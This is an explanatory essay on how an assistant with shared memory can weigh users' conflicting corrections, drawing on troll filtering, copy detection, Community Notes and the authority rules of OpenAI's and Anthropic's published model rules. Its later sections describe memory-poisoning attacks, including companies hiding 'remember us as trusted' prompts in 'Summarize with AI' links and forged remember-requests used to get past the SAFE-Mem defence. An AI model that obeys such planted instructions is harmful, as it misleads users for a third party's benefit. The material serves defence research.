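Crowdsensus assumed that unreliable users mostly made honest mistakes, but chatbots also attract people who teach them falsehoods on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a benchmark for learning from a mixture of honest users and "trolls".

The task was to train a classifier to sort messages into safe and unsafe, using labels supplied by users. Each experiment used about 200 messages, around ten from each user. Half the users were honest. The ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

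The filters compared each user's labels with the predictions of a classifier that hadn't seen those labels in training. One filter removed individual examples where the label and prediction disagreed. Another removed all examples from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. A combined filter removed all examples from the worst users, then removed individual disagreements from everyone else. The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on a clean test set, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

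| Users mixed with the honest ones | No filter | Remove examples | Remove users | Combined | All bad labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Trolls who reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Trolls who label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Trolls who send only disguised unsafe text, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

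Looking at each user's labels together helps because one odd label may be the classifier's own error, but eight odd labels out of ten from the same person probably aren't. The combined filter came fairly close to the result with every bad label removed, and it made the result only one percentage point worse when there were no trolls.

Results were worse when the trolls sent only disguised unsafe text, such as insults without rude words, and labelled it safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the classifier never saw such text with a correct label, so it couldn't detect that the labels were wrong. The filter that removed whole users removed none of the honest users' examples, but it missed 37% of the trolls' examples. An assistant could have similar difficulty catching a user who repeats a single falsehood that the model doesn't recognize.

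The messages in SafetyMix were real, but the trolls were invented. For a more realistic check, Ju and colleagues took 527 messages that the public had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and asked paid reviewers which were poor responses. A filter that used a user's other messages as well again outperformed one that used each message alone.

The classifier was tiny by today's standards, and current models would probably recognize far more of the disguised text. But they still can't recognize a false claim about the practice's own invoices from its wording. Wikipedia's newer models combine the same two kinds of evidence, the content of the edit and the identity of the editor. Research on assistants' memory has mostly not examined whether an assistant can learn which of several users to believe. Benchmarks such as *PersistBench* and *MemSyco-Bench* instead test what an assistant does with one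 user's notes.

### What newcomers lose

A receptionist who started on Monday has no record. With α and β both set to 1, their weight is zero, so the assistant would ignore their corrections even if they had just spoken to the laboratory. Their weight could stay at zero for a long time if nobody checks claims from people with zero weight.

Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, measured a similar effect. They trained models to predict which edits would be reverted, some with information about the editor, such as whether the editor was anonymous, and some without. An anonymous editor may have years of experience, but the model treats them like somebody with no history.

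| Measure | Without information about the editor | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a reverted edit as riskier than one that stayed | 84% | 88% |
| The same, among anonymous edits only | 78% | 79% |
| Accuracy on anonymous edits, half of them reverted | 64% | 55% |
| How many times as often it flags anonymous edits as registered ones | 3.1 | 9.5 |

Adding information about the editor made the model better overall and left its ranking of anonymous edits about as good as before. But at the standard threshold, which flags any edit with a score above 0.5, its accuracy on the balanced sample of anonymous edits fell towards the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because many good anonymous edits now scored above the threshold. Editors reverted anonymous edits 7.9 times as often as registered users' edits, so a ratio above one isn't unfair in itself. The model with editor information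 exaggerated the difference, though less than ORES, which had a ratio of 20. Trokhymovych and colleagues also cite earlier research that linked automated rejection to Wikipedia's trouble keeping new editors.

Wikipedia has little choice about starting newcomers at a low weight, but an employer can start them higher. A receptionist with a poor record can't come back as someone else, because the practice issues the logins. New staff can therefore start with the average record of earlier new staff. If those earlier staff were right about 80% of the time, setting α to 8 and β to 2 gives a newcomer a weight of 1.39, more than three times that of an established colleague who is right 60% of the time. The assistant can also make a point of checking a newcomer's first few claims, so that they soon have a record of their own.

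A public assistant with free accounts is closer to Wikipedia's position. It can reasonably give almost no weight to a new account's corrections about facts that affect strangers. It can still accept "call me Sam" immediately, because that correction doesn't depend on a track record.

### Different subjects, and trust that someone abuses

A single score per person hides what they are good at. Suppose a hygienist has been right 19 times out of 20 about instruments and 3 times out of 5 about invoices. With α and β at 1, the combined record gives a weight of 1.75. Separate records give 2.30 for instruments and 0.29 for invoices, so the single score would make the assistant trust the hygienist far too much about invoices.

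Separate scores for each subject are more accurate in principle, but each one is based on fewer claims. A sensible compromise is to start a new subject from the person's overall record and give results in that subject more weight as they accumulate. The subjects also need to be broad, since a score for "invoices from the laboratory in March" would never have enough data.

A track record also depends on how hard the corrections are. Someone who only corrects the spelling of patients' names will have an excellent record, while someone who handles disputed insurance rules will make more mistakes, so their scores don't show which of them to ask about insurance.

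People can also exploit a good record. Somebody could make 50 correct but trivial corrections and then tell the assistant that double the dose of the painkiller is safe. Their weight would then be 3.93, which multiplies the odds of whatever they say by 51. If the assistant had put the chance that the dose is safe at one in a thousand, the claim would raise it to about 5%. That is still far too low to act on, so the assistant's medical knowledge would protect patients. Its knowledge offers less protection against a plausible lie, such as a false claim that the laboratory has changed its bank account.

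A lifetime average is also slow to reflect a change in someone's accuracy. If the same person is then wrong five times in a row, their estimated accuracy is still 89%. If only their last ten claims counted, five right and five wrong, their weight would be zero. Recent results should therefore count for more, although this also makes the score fluctuate more when an honest person has a bad week.

WikiTrust limited what one trusted editor could do. It recorded the last few people who had raised the reputation of each word and didn't let them raise it again, so text could reach a high reputation only if several trusted editors had left it in place. By the same principle, an assistant should still check corrections to payments, patients' records and doses against a second source, even when the person making them has an excellent record. This adds little work, because few corrections are of this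 kind.

### Keeping scores on colleagues

To calculate any of these weights, the assistant has to keep a record of who said what and whether it was wrong. For the dental practice, that amounts to a file on each employee's mistakes. A manager might want to consult it when setting pay, and staff who suspected this would probably stop correcting the assistant.

Adler and colleagues chose not to display editors' reputations because they didn't want to change the social experience of contributing to Wikipedia. Contributors still kept asking them how WikiTrust measured the quality of an edit. The researchers concluded that people care deeply about how a system scores them, even when nobody can see the result, and that they tend to regard a system they can't understand as arbitrary or unfair.

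Crowdsensus could use complicated methods because its users never saw their scores. A score that staff can see and challenge has to be simple enough to explain, such as "right 19 times out of 20 about instruments", even if a more complicated one would predict slightly better. The simple score seems the better choice at work, since an error in it could affect somebody's job. The assistant can keep the counts, discard the list of individual mistakes, and show each person's figures only to that person, not to the manager or anyone else.

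A small team may not need scores. If each receptionist makes two checkable claims a month, the assistant has only 12 to judge them by after half a year, and someone who is right 80% of the time still has a 7% chance of getting all 12 right. It would be quicker to check a claim directly, for example by ringing the laboratory to ask whether it collects on Saturdays.

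## When agreement among users is evidence

Suppose nobody at the laboratory answers the phone. Four colleagues tell the assistant that the laboratory doesn't collect on Saturdays, and one says that it does. Each of the four is right 75% of the time on questions like this, and the fifth is right 95% of the time. In the log-odds vote, each of the four has a weight of 1.10. Their total is 4.39 and the fifth colleague's weight is 2.94, so the assistant should believe the four. The probability that they are right is about 81%.

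That total is correct only if each of the four found out separately. If three of them only repeated what the first had told them, the group has one person's evidence, with a weight of 1.10. The fifth colleague then has about an 86% probability of being right, even though everyone has said the same things.

Support for a claim is independent when the people who agree did not get the claim from each other or from a common source. Four receptionists who read the same out-of-date notice count as one source, even if they never discussed it.

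The assistant often can't be sure whether someone copied. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) handles this by multiplying each source's weight by the probability that it gave the answer independently. If each of the three colleagues has a 20% chance of having checked for themselves, the group's weight is 1.10 × (1 + 3 × 0.2), or 1.76, and the fifth colleague still wins. The group would win only if that chance were above about 56%.

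### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

People seldom mention where they heard something, but *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) shows how a program can estimate from the answers alone who copied. Its method, DEPEN, relies on the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two receptionists who give the laboratory's correct phone number may each have looked it up, but if both give a number with the same two digits swapped, they probably share a source.

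The researchers illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five scientists. The first source is right about all five, the second about three and the third about two. The fourth copies the third exactly, and the fifth copies it with an extra mistake. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong, because one source's errors appear three times. Discounting the copies leaves only one employer undecided, and giving more weight to the more accurate sources settles that one correctly too.

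For each question that two sources have both answered, DEPEN updates the odds that one copied from the other. In the table, *c* is the share of answers that a copier copies, ε is the share of independent answers that are wrong, and *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. The numbers use *c* = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, as in the researchers' main test.

| The two sources give | The odds of copying are multiplied by | With 100 possible wrong answers | With a yes-or-no question |
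|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 1 + cε/(1 − ε) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 1 − c + cn/ε | 400 | 4.2 |
| Different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose two receptionists have each answered ten questions, and we put the chance of copying at 20% before comparing their answers. They gave the same right answer to eight questions, the same wrong answer to one and different answers to one. The chance of copying rises to 99% if the shared mistake was one of 100 possible wrong answers, but only to 47% if the question was yes-or-no. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the laboratory collects on Saturdays, are therefore poor for detecting copying.

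The method also needs many sources. Recognizing a shared mistake requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires knowing who copied. Like Crowdsensus, the method starts with a guess and improves both estimates in turn. But if three people repeat one mistake and only one person knows better, the mistake looks like the right answer and the three look accurate. In one simulation by Dong and colleagues, where independent sources were wrong 90% of the time, the copiers' answers gradually came to dominate the results. This stopped when the researchers added more independent sources.

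Pairs of sources must also have answered many of the same questions. The main test used 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common, and Dong and colleagues judged 508 of those pairs likely to be dependent. A dental practice with eight staff has 28 pairs, and few of them would have answered the same ten questions.

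With enough data, the method works well. The researchers checked the results for 100 books against the books' covers. A majority vote among bookstores gave the right authors for 71% of them. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and also weighting bookstores by accuracy raised it to 87%. Being copied by other bookstores was no sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores was right 58% of the time.

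*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes fails to reveal copying when people copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes. This does little harm until the source gets something wrong and everyone who copies it repeats the error.

When a person makes a correction, an assistant can often avoid this guesswork by asking "Did you see that yourself, or did somebody tell you?" and saving the answer with the note. People forget where they heard things, but the assistant would still learn more from an imperfect answer than from ten old questions about phone numbers.

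### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Copying can also happen inside the memory system, when someone reads a saved claim and repeats it as if it were new. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to measure how well admission rules handle this kind of copying.

In the live part of the benchmark, six AI agents share a store for six rounds. In each round, the agents read any documents assigned to them and the claims already in the store, then propose new claims. An admission rule determines which of these claims enter the store. Finally, another copy of the model answers a question using only the store.

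The researchers invented every scenario, so they knew which claims were true and which documents copied others. In one scenario, two agents receive conflicting reports about whom a county board has appointed its head. Two rounds later, another agent receives an official record that confirms one of the reports. The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and the much more capable Claude Opus 5.

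They compared eight rules. The table combines three that discount copies, including a version of DEPEN, because their results were similar. Each range runs from the lowest result among the four models to the highest.

| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False final answers | Correct final answers, where the scenario had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
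| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Ask a model to judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Discount copies (three rules) | 12–33% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 13–17% |
| Require an official type of source | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The majority vote admitted between 65% and 100% of false claims with three of the models. With Llama it admitted only 11%, mostly because Llama's agents repeated false claims without citing a source. Yet 45% of Llama's final answers were false, since a single admitted copy is enough to mislead a reader. The vote was also lenient, admitting any claim that had one supporting citation and no visible contradiction, so its results are weak evidence about a rule that requires several people to agree.

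Discounting copies kept out most false claims, but it kept out an even larger share of the true ones. The rules that did this admitted nothing in the 60 basic set-ups for each model, although some of those set-ups included a second source that appeared to be independent. At the dental practice, a rule like this would reject most of what only one person knows, such as a message from the one receptionist who took the laboratory's call.

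These rules also identified copies by their wording. They rejected a false claim every time a second document repeated it word for word. When the second document reworded the claim, the rules usually accepted it, and 65% to 72% of the final answers were false. People nearly always reword what they pass on, so comparing wording would catch few of the claims that colleagues copy from each other.

Requiring an official type of source gave the best balance, with false answers in 6% to 9% of set-ups. The rule admitted a claim if a recent document of an official type supported it and nothing contradicted it. It worked because the scenarios labelled their documents, and it failed when a false claim carried an official label. In scenarios where an agent had to combine a later document with a background fact, the rule never led to a correct answer.

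Li and colleagues also tested a rule that was given perfect information about which documents were copies, which no real system would have. The rule rejected every copied claim, including the true ones. When a second, independently written document supported the claim, the rule admitted 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones. The information about copying therefore did not help separate true claims from false ones in this test. But the researchers had written the second document to support the false claim. In ordinary life, two people who check a phone number separately will seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is evidence.

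When the store held one false belief and no true one, the answering model repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. Nothing after the admission rule corrected the mistake. The model's instructions described the store as "vetted" and told it to use nothing else, so this doesn't show that models accept everything they read. When the store also held the true belief, 15% of answers gave only the false one and 29% gave both. This comparison comes from a single type of scenario, but it suggests that an assistant should keep a credible dissenting note even when more people support the other side.

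In a further test, the researchers admitted every claim to the store and stopped the agents from reading it. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims that agents proposed fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per set-up, so about three quarters of the claims had depended on agents reading each other's. The number of false beliefs written to the store fell only from 28 to 27 across 60 set-ups. Reading the store had added a great deal of agreement but few new errors. Because the test admitted every claim, it doesn't show whether the extra agreement would have satisfied a rule that counts supporters.

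The writers in this benchmark were AI agents that knew only what was in their documents and the store. A human writer, such as a receptionist, can also ring the laboratory, notice that an invoice has come back, or lie, so the percentages don't predict how often a shared memory would fail among people. The finding about readers should carry over better, because in both cases a language model reads the notes and writes the answer.

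The echo can also occur with people. If the assistant tells three receptionists that Priya no longer handles invoices, and each later mentions it in a request, the assistant will have three apparent confirmations of its own note. It can guard against this by keeping a log of whom it has told. A statement from someone in the log should add no weight unless that person has since checked it. Relying on writers to disclose this may not be enough. The researchers told their agents to declare any shared belief that a claim relied on, but in the basic set-ups Qwen's agents did so for none of their 78 claims.

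### Fake accounts and fake ratings

The discussion so far assumes that the users who agree are real people. A business issues its own logins, so a receptionist can't easily invent three colleagues. On a public service with free accounts, anyone can invent extra users, and giving each new account a low weight is only a partial defence. If the system assumes that a new account is right 55% of the time, its weight is 0.20, and 15 such accounts outweigh one user who is right 95% of the time.

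Recommender systems have faced this problem for decades. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, simulated attacks on a film recommender with about a million ratings from 7,463 users. They added 25 to 100 fake users, who gave fairly ordinary ratings to most films but extreme ratings to a few chosen ones.

One common algorithm bases recommendations on users with similar tastes. With this algorithm, 100 fake users, little more than 1% of the total, made the chosen films appear 19 times as often in a person's top 40 recommendations. An algorithm that compared films instead of users was much harder to manipulate, although some attacks still made the films appear at least three times as often.

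The attacks raised the system's average error by at most 0.023 points on a five-point scale, so an operator who watched only that figure could easily have missed them. An operator could also miss an attack on an assistant's memory this way, because a campaign to change one company's phone number would barely alter the share of all answers that were correct.

Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote with the first algorithm, because the fake ratings had few genuine ones to outweigh. Lam and Riedl suggest getting the first ratings of a new item from a trusted source, such as professional critics. Most facts in a shared memory are like new films, since only one or two people have ever mentioned them. A public assistant could likewise check a business's phone number with the business before letting users vote on the number.

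These fake users all rated every film, which would have made them easy to spot. Later attackers could coordinate more carefully. *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System*, by Su, Zeng and Chen, described attacks by organized groups as a new form of the problem. Copy detection can expose a group whose members behave too much alike, but careful coordination can evade it too. In simulations by Dong and colleagues, 1,000 fake sources that copied everything from a leader could not change a single answer against 25 ordinary sources. Six fake sources could change an answer when they copied only half of their other answers and picked the rest at random, because they then looked independent.

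### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter), asks for a different kind of agreement. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), at Twitter, described the original algorithm, which predicts each rating as

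predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The first term, μ, is the same for every rating, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls it the "General Mood". The second, i_u, measures how generous rater *u* tends to be. The third, i_n, measures how helpful people find note *n* after the formula accounts for the other terms.

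The last term accounts for viewpoint. The rater has a position f_u and the note has a position f_n on the same scale, with zero in the middle. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The system fits all these numbers together, without being given anyone's politics, so that the predictions match the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty on large values.

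X normally publishes a note only if its i_n is at least 0.40. Suppose that μ is 0.2 and every rater is equally generous (i_u = 0). Suppose also that raters fall into two camps, with nine in ten at position +1 and the rest at −1.

| | First camp's average rating | Second camp's average rating | Overall average | i_n | f_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that one camp loves | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
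| Note that both camps like | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A plain average would favour the first note. The formula attributes much of that note's popularity to the first camp's viewpoint, so more raters from that camp would not help it much. This example leaves out the penalty and some other conditions that X applies.

The penalty matters a great deal for notes with few ratings. It has about the same effect as giving every note nine extra ratings of zero (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). After allowing for raters' viewpoints and generosity, a note with 50 ratings has to beat the expected rating by an average of 0.47 points, and one with 10 ratings by 0.76. The penalty limits the influence of a few early enthusiasts, but it also holds back good notes that few people see.

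Bridging looks for agreement between people from opposite camps. Such agreement is valuable because the bias of a single camp is unlikely to explain it, but it isn't necessarily independent support, since both people may have read the same mistaken news report. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, X's algorithm also places each rater on only one scale, so it can miss disagreements that don't follow that scale.

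### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that X publishes seem good. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and others in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. X also shows some notes to randomly chosen users, who are less likely to have seen the post because of an interest in its subject. Excluding ratings other than "helpful" and "not helpful", about 91% of these users' ratings of published notes were "helpful". That is reassuring about bias, but a reader can find a note helpful without knowing whether it is true.

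Coverage is much worse. X published 91,670, or about 11%, of the 857,256 notes that users wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Meta's version of the system published 6% of proposed notes, according to a March 2026 Oversight Board report that Laprevotte cites. Some unpublished notes are bad, but many just have too few ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met the algorithm's other main conditions and found that a third had good enough ratings on average and needed only more of them. Among the older of these notes, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

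Published notes also tend to appear late, an average of 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as it was for five notes that X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. On X's past data, this rule would have published 35,945 additional notes. Randomly chosen users rated these about as highly as the notes that only X's current system published. When both systems published a note, the new rule typically did so 0.9 hours sooner.

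The proposal would make it easier for attackers to get notes published but harder for them to block notes. In Laprevotte's tests, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0% under X's current system. A single account could block 5.6% of its targets, down from 24.4%. Any threshold involves a similar tradeoff, because requiring less evidence to publish a note reduces the number of accounts an attacker needs to control.

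Attackers can also try to imitate disagreement by having some of their accounts build up a record on one side and some on the other, so that their later agreement seems to come from opposing camps. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies this kind of coordinated manipulation. It notes that X has safeguards beyond the basic formula, including a search for groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period to collect more ratings for a note that seems helpful.

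### When an assistant could use this test

Bridging would suit a public assistant whose users dispute its answer on a subject such as who started a riot. Supporters of one side may send thousands of corrections, and some may use several accounts. If the developer let a correction affect everyone only when users who normally disagree agreed on it, the larger side couldn't win by numbers alone. The developer could often tolerate rejecting nine corrections in ten and waiting a day for the rest, since the assistant would keep its existing answer in the meantime.

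Agreement among users would be a bad test for news that people need at once, such as a road closure. It would also exclude true statements that one group of users refuses to accept, and it couldn't replace a dosing reference for checking a claim about a painkiller. Corrections that one person is entitled to decide, such as "call me Sam", don't need other users' agreement.

The formula would be useless at a dental practice with eight people, who don't produce enough ratings to estimate anyone's viewpoint. But the assistant can still seek agreement from someone with a reason to object. Suppose two hygienists who want more time with each patient tell it that patients prefer hour-long appointments. A third hygienist who wants the same change adds little by agreeing. The assistant has much better evidence if the receptionist, who has to fit those appointments into the day, says that patients keep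 asking for them.

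## Claims of authority and how to check them

An assistant can settle a disputed correction by asking the person in charge, as small businesses often do, provided it can tell who that person is. Suppose it receives the message "As your manager, I want quotes to go out without my checking them." The manager has the authority to decide this, but anybody at the front desk could have typed the message.

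An authority signal is anything an assistant takes as a sign that a writer has the right to decide a matter. Software can verify some of these signals, such as a login, an administrator role or an instruction that comes through the operator's own settings. Others exist only as text, such as a job title, a confident tone or the phrase "as your manager".

### What a login proves

A login is evidence of identity because an impostor usually can't produce one. Typing "I'm the manager" is as easy for an impostor as for the manager, so it barely changes the odds that the user is the manager. It may even lower them slightly, since a manager who has logged in under their own name has little reason to announce it.

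However, a login identifies an account, not the person at the keyboard. "Call me Sam" went wrong at the dental practice because Sam was using a colleague's login. A role can also cover less than its name suggests. The administrator of the practice's assistant may be an outside IT contractor, who can change the memory settings but has no say in how the practice checks quotes. The practice therefore needs a short list of which account has authority over which matters, for example the manager's for quotes and opening hours, and the senior dentist's for clinical procedures.

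The software has to keep the record of who sent each message separate from the text that people write. If it identifies the manager's messages by adding the line "From: the manager", a receptionist can type the same line. The Correlated Promotion Benchmark's rule requiring an official type of source had a similar weakness, since it failed when a false claim carried an official label.

### Authority over actions and authority on facts

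Philosophers distinguish practical authority, which gives people a reason to do what someone says, from theoretical authority, which gives them a reason to believe it. The manager has practical authority over quotes, while the receptionist who speaks to the laboratory every week has theoretical authority about when it collects.

A verified role is good evidence of practical authority, because the practice assigned the role. It is weaker evidence about facts. The manager's login adds almost no support to a claim about a painkiller's dose, while a dentist's professional registration adds more because it shows relevant training.

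The same sentence can be a decision from one person and a report from another. "We close at five on Fridays" sets the hours if the manager types it, but only describes them if a receptionist does. A note therefore has to record the writer's role at the time as well as their name.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI assigns each instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when instructions conflict, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company adopted this order in September 2025:

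1. Root: rules from OpenAI that nobody can override in a conversation
2. System: further rules that developers and users cannot override
3. Developer: instructions from the business that builds on the model, which is the operator in the terms used here
4. User: instructions from the person using the assistant
5. Guideline: defaults that a user or developer can change

A user can override the assistant's default against abuse by asking it to make fun of them, but no user can override the rule against helping to make a bomb.

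OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this version includes an updated chain of command. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

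The new version's subsection "consider context carefully" covers how memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Treating a memory as evidence of a person's wishes works well for "call me Sam". It is less helpful for "send quotes without asking the manager", because a note can show that somebody wanted this without showing that they could authorize it.

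The receptionist and the manager who share the memory are both users, so their instructions have equal authority unless the operator tells the assistant to treat them differently. The order of authority ranks only instructions, so it doesn't determine whose statement of fact the assistant should believe.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, required the model to treat instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information unless the user said otherwise, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a tool's output can sometimes have implicit authority, if following it matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, the assistant can reasonably follow the steps in a printer's manual when a user asks it to set up the printer.

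A saved note is hard to place in this scheme because it may reach the model as the output of a memory tool but contain an order the user gave last month, a sentence from a supplier's website or a colleague's guess. The assistant can't assign the note a level without knowing which of these it contains.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under it, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users. The ranking isn't strict, because users keep some protections that operators can't remove. For example, an operator can restrict what Claude helps with, but can't turn it against the users it is serving.

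The constitution compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer and a user to a relatively trusted adult member of the public. An operator can have Claude trust a user more, for instance by telling it to believe what users say about their jobs. An operator can also give different users authority over different matters, so the dental practice could put the manager in charge of quotes and the senior dentist in charge of clinical procedures.

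Anthropic also says Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If part of a user's message supposedly comes from the operator, Claude should be more cautious when that text loosens a restriction than when it adds one. For example, a false claim to be the manager does little harm if it only makes the assistant check more quotes. Claude should treat instructions inside an email or a search result as information about that email or result, rather than simply follow them.

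Under the constitution's rules for AI agents, when Claude writes memories for itself, it should make any approvals in them easy to verify. If another AI agent passes on an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved it. By the same reasoning, the note "the manager agreed to unchecked quotes" is a report, and the assistant should be able to trace it to the manager's own message before acting on it.

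Neither company's order of authority determines how long an approval lasts. The manager may have agreed to unchecked quotes for one busy week, or may have left the practice since. An operator can attach each approval to a role and a date, so that it lapses or comes up for review when someone else takes over the role.

### "Summarize with AI" links

Memory poisoning means getting a false or self-serving claim saved in an assistant's memory so that it shapes later answers. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were doing this to promote themselves. Its security researchers found over 50 different prompts (text addressed to a model) that 31 companies in 14 industries had hidden in links, often behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A reader who clicked one would get a summary of the article, but the prompt also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted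 source or to recommend it first.

The researchers collected the links by reviewing email traffic for 60 days. Every case involved a real business, not a criminal group, and one was a security company. Several prompts promoted health or financial services. The most aggressive ones were written to save entire advertisements, with product features and selling points. Free tools that generate such buttons helped the practice spread.

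These numbers count attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many succeeded. It noted that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. They are therefore good evidence that companies want to influence assistants' memories, but not that companies have changed the answers many people get.

Text from a website can be mistaken for the user's wish in two ways. In the cases Microsoft found, a link opens the assistant with a message already filled in. The software records that text as the user's message, although the company behind the link wrote it and the user may never have read it. The text can also be hidden in a page that the user asks the assistant to read. The page and the user's request then both enter the context window, and if the assistant saves only "the team has approved this product", the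 note doesn't show that the claim came from the page.

A claim that a source is trustworthy can do more damage than a single false fact, because it affects how the assistant treats everything else from that source. Microsoft points out that many of the promoted sites have comment sections. If the assistant trusts the whole site, it may also trust a stranger's comment there.

An assistant could reduce the problem by treating pre-filled text as the website's words until the user edits or confirms it. It could also show the user any request to remember something before acting on it. Most people at a dental practice would notice a prompt such as "Remember this supplier as the best source for implants?"

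### How SAFE-Mem separates a report from a permission

*SAFE-Mem*, a system for governing an agent's memory, prevents outside text from gaining the user's authority. A model sorts each claim into one of five kinds according to who or what would have to comply with it. The examples here are from the dental practice.

| Kind | What has to comply with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Nothing | "The supplier's website calls these gloves the best" |
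| Attribute | Answers about that person or thing | "The new hygienist is left-handed" |
| Preference | Choices made for that person | "The manager likes short letters" |
| Rule | Every future occasion of that type | "Every quote must list each item's price" |
| Permission | Decisions about what the assistant may do or whom it should believe | "Quotes can go out unchecked" |

The source sets a ceiling. A user's own message can establish anything up to a permission, but only for that user. Another participant in a conversation can establish attributes of themselves. A web page, email or document can establish only a description, however it is worded. If κ(*c*) is the kind of claim *c* and α(*c*) is the highest kind its source can establish, the assistant can use the claim at the level

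λ(*c*) = min(κ(*c*), α(*c*))

Suppose a supplier writes on its page that the practice has approved the supplier's implants. The claim is worded as a permission, but this source can establish only a description, so the claim counts as a description. The assistant can use it to answer "What did that page say?" When someone asks "Which implants should we order?", SAFE-Mem keeps the claim out of the context window.

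SAFE-Mem also requires the model to prove that the user wanted something saved by copying the exact words of the request from the user's own message. If the user writes "keep the settings in this document", the settings gain the user's authority, but only up to the kind of claim the user asked to keep. A request to remember a preference therefore can't turn a line in the document into a permission.

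The researchers tested SAFE-Mem on four models with MPBench, a benchmark of requests that come with web pages, emails and other documents. About half of them contain an attack. The table shows the range across the models and includes results for a stricter defence that withholds everything derived from outside text.

| Measure | No defence | Withhold all outside text | SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|
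| Attacks that affected the answer | 10.9–49.8% | 0.5–2.7% | 1.5–6.2% |
| Requests to remember that worked | 71.5–79.5% | 2.0–9.6% | 83.1–86.3% |
| Mere suggestions in documents that the assistant did not present as facts about the user | 35.1–45.8% | 94.7–98.7% | 48.4–51.4% |

The stricter defence blocked slightly more attacks on most of the models, but it made memory nearly useless, because most of what users asked the assistant to remember came with outside text. SAFE-Mem's weakest result is in the last row, where the assistant still presented a harmless suggestion in a document as a fact about the user roughly half the time.

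The researchers then rewrote the attacks to get around the defence. Signing the text with the account owner's name made little difference, even to undefended models. Adding a forged request to remember the text was more effective, raising the success rate against undefended Claude Haiku 5.5 from 10.9% to 30.9%. With SAFE-Mem, no rewritten attack succeeded more than 7.6% of the time on any of the three models in this test.

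Keeping a claim out of the context window also worked better than labelling it. When SAFE-Mem included such claims in the context window but labelled them as mere descriptions, successful attacks rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with the older GPT-4o-mini.

In a test with hospital records and GPT-4o-mini, an attacker who shared the agent's memory with other users planted misleading reasoning in it, so that someone else's questions about one patient would bring up another patient's records. Without a defence, 69% of the code that the agent ran targeted the wrong patient. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still wrote such code for 72.4% of the questions, but a check before each action blocked all of it. Giving every user a separate memory also stopped the attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that legitimate questions would have retrieved, compared with 2% for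 SAFE-Mem.

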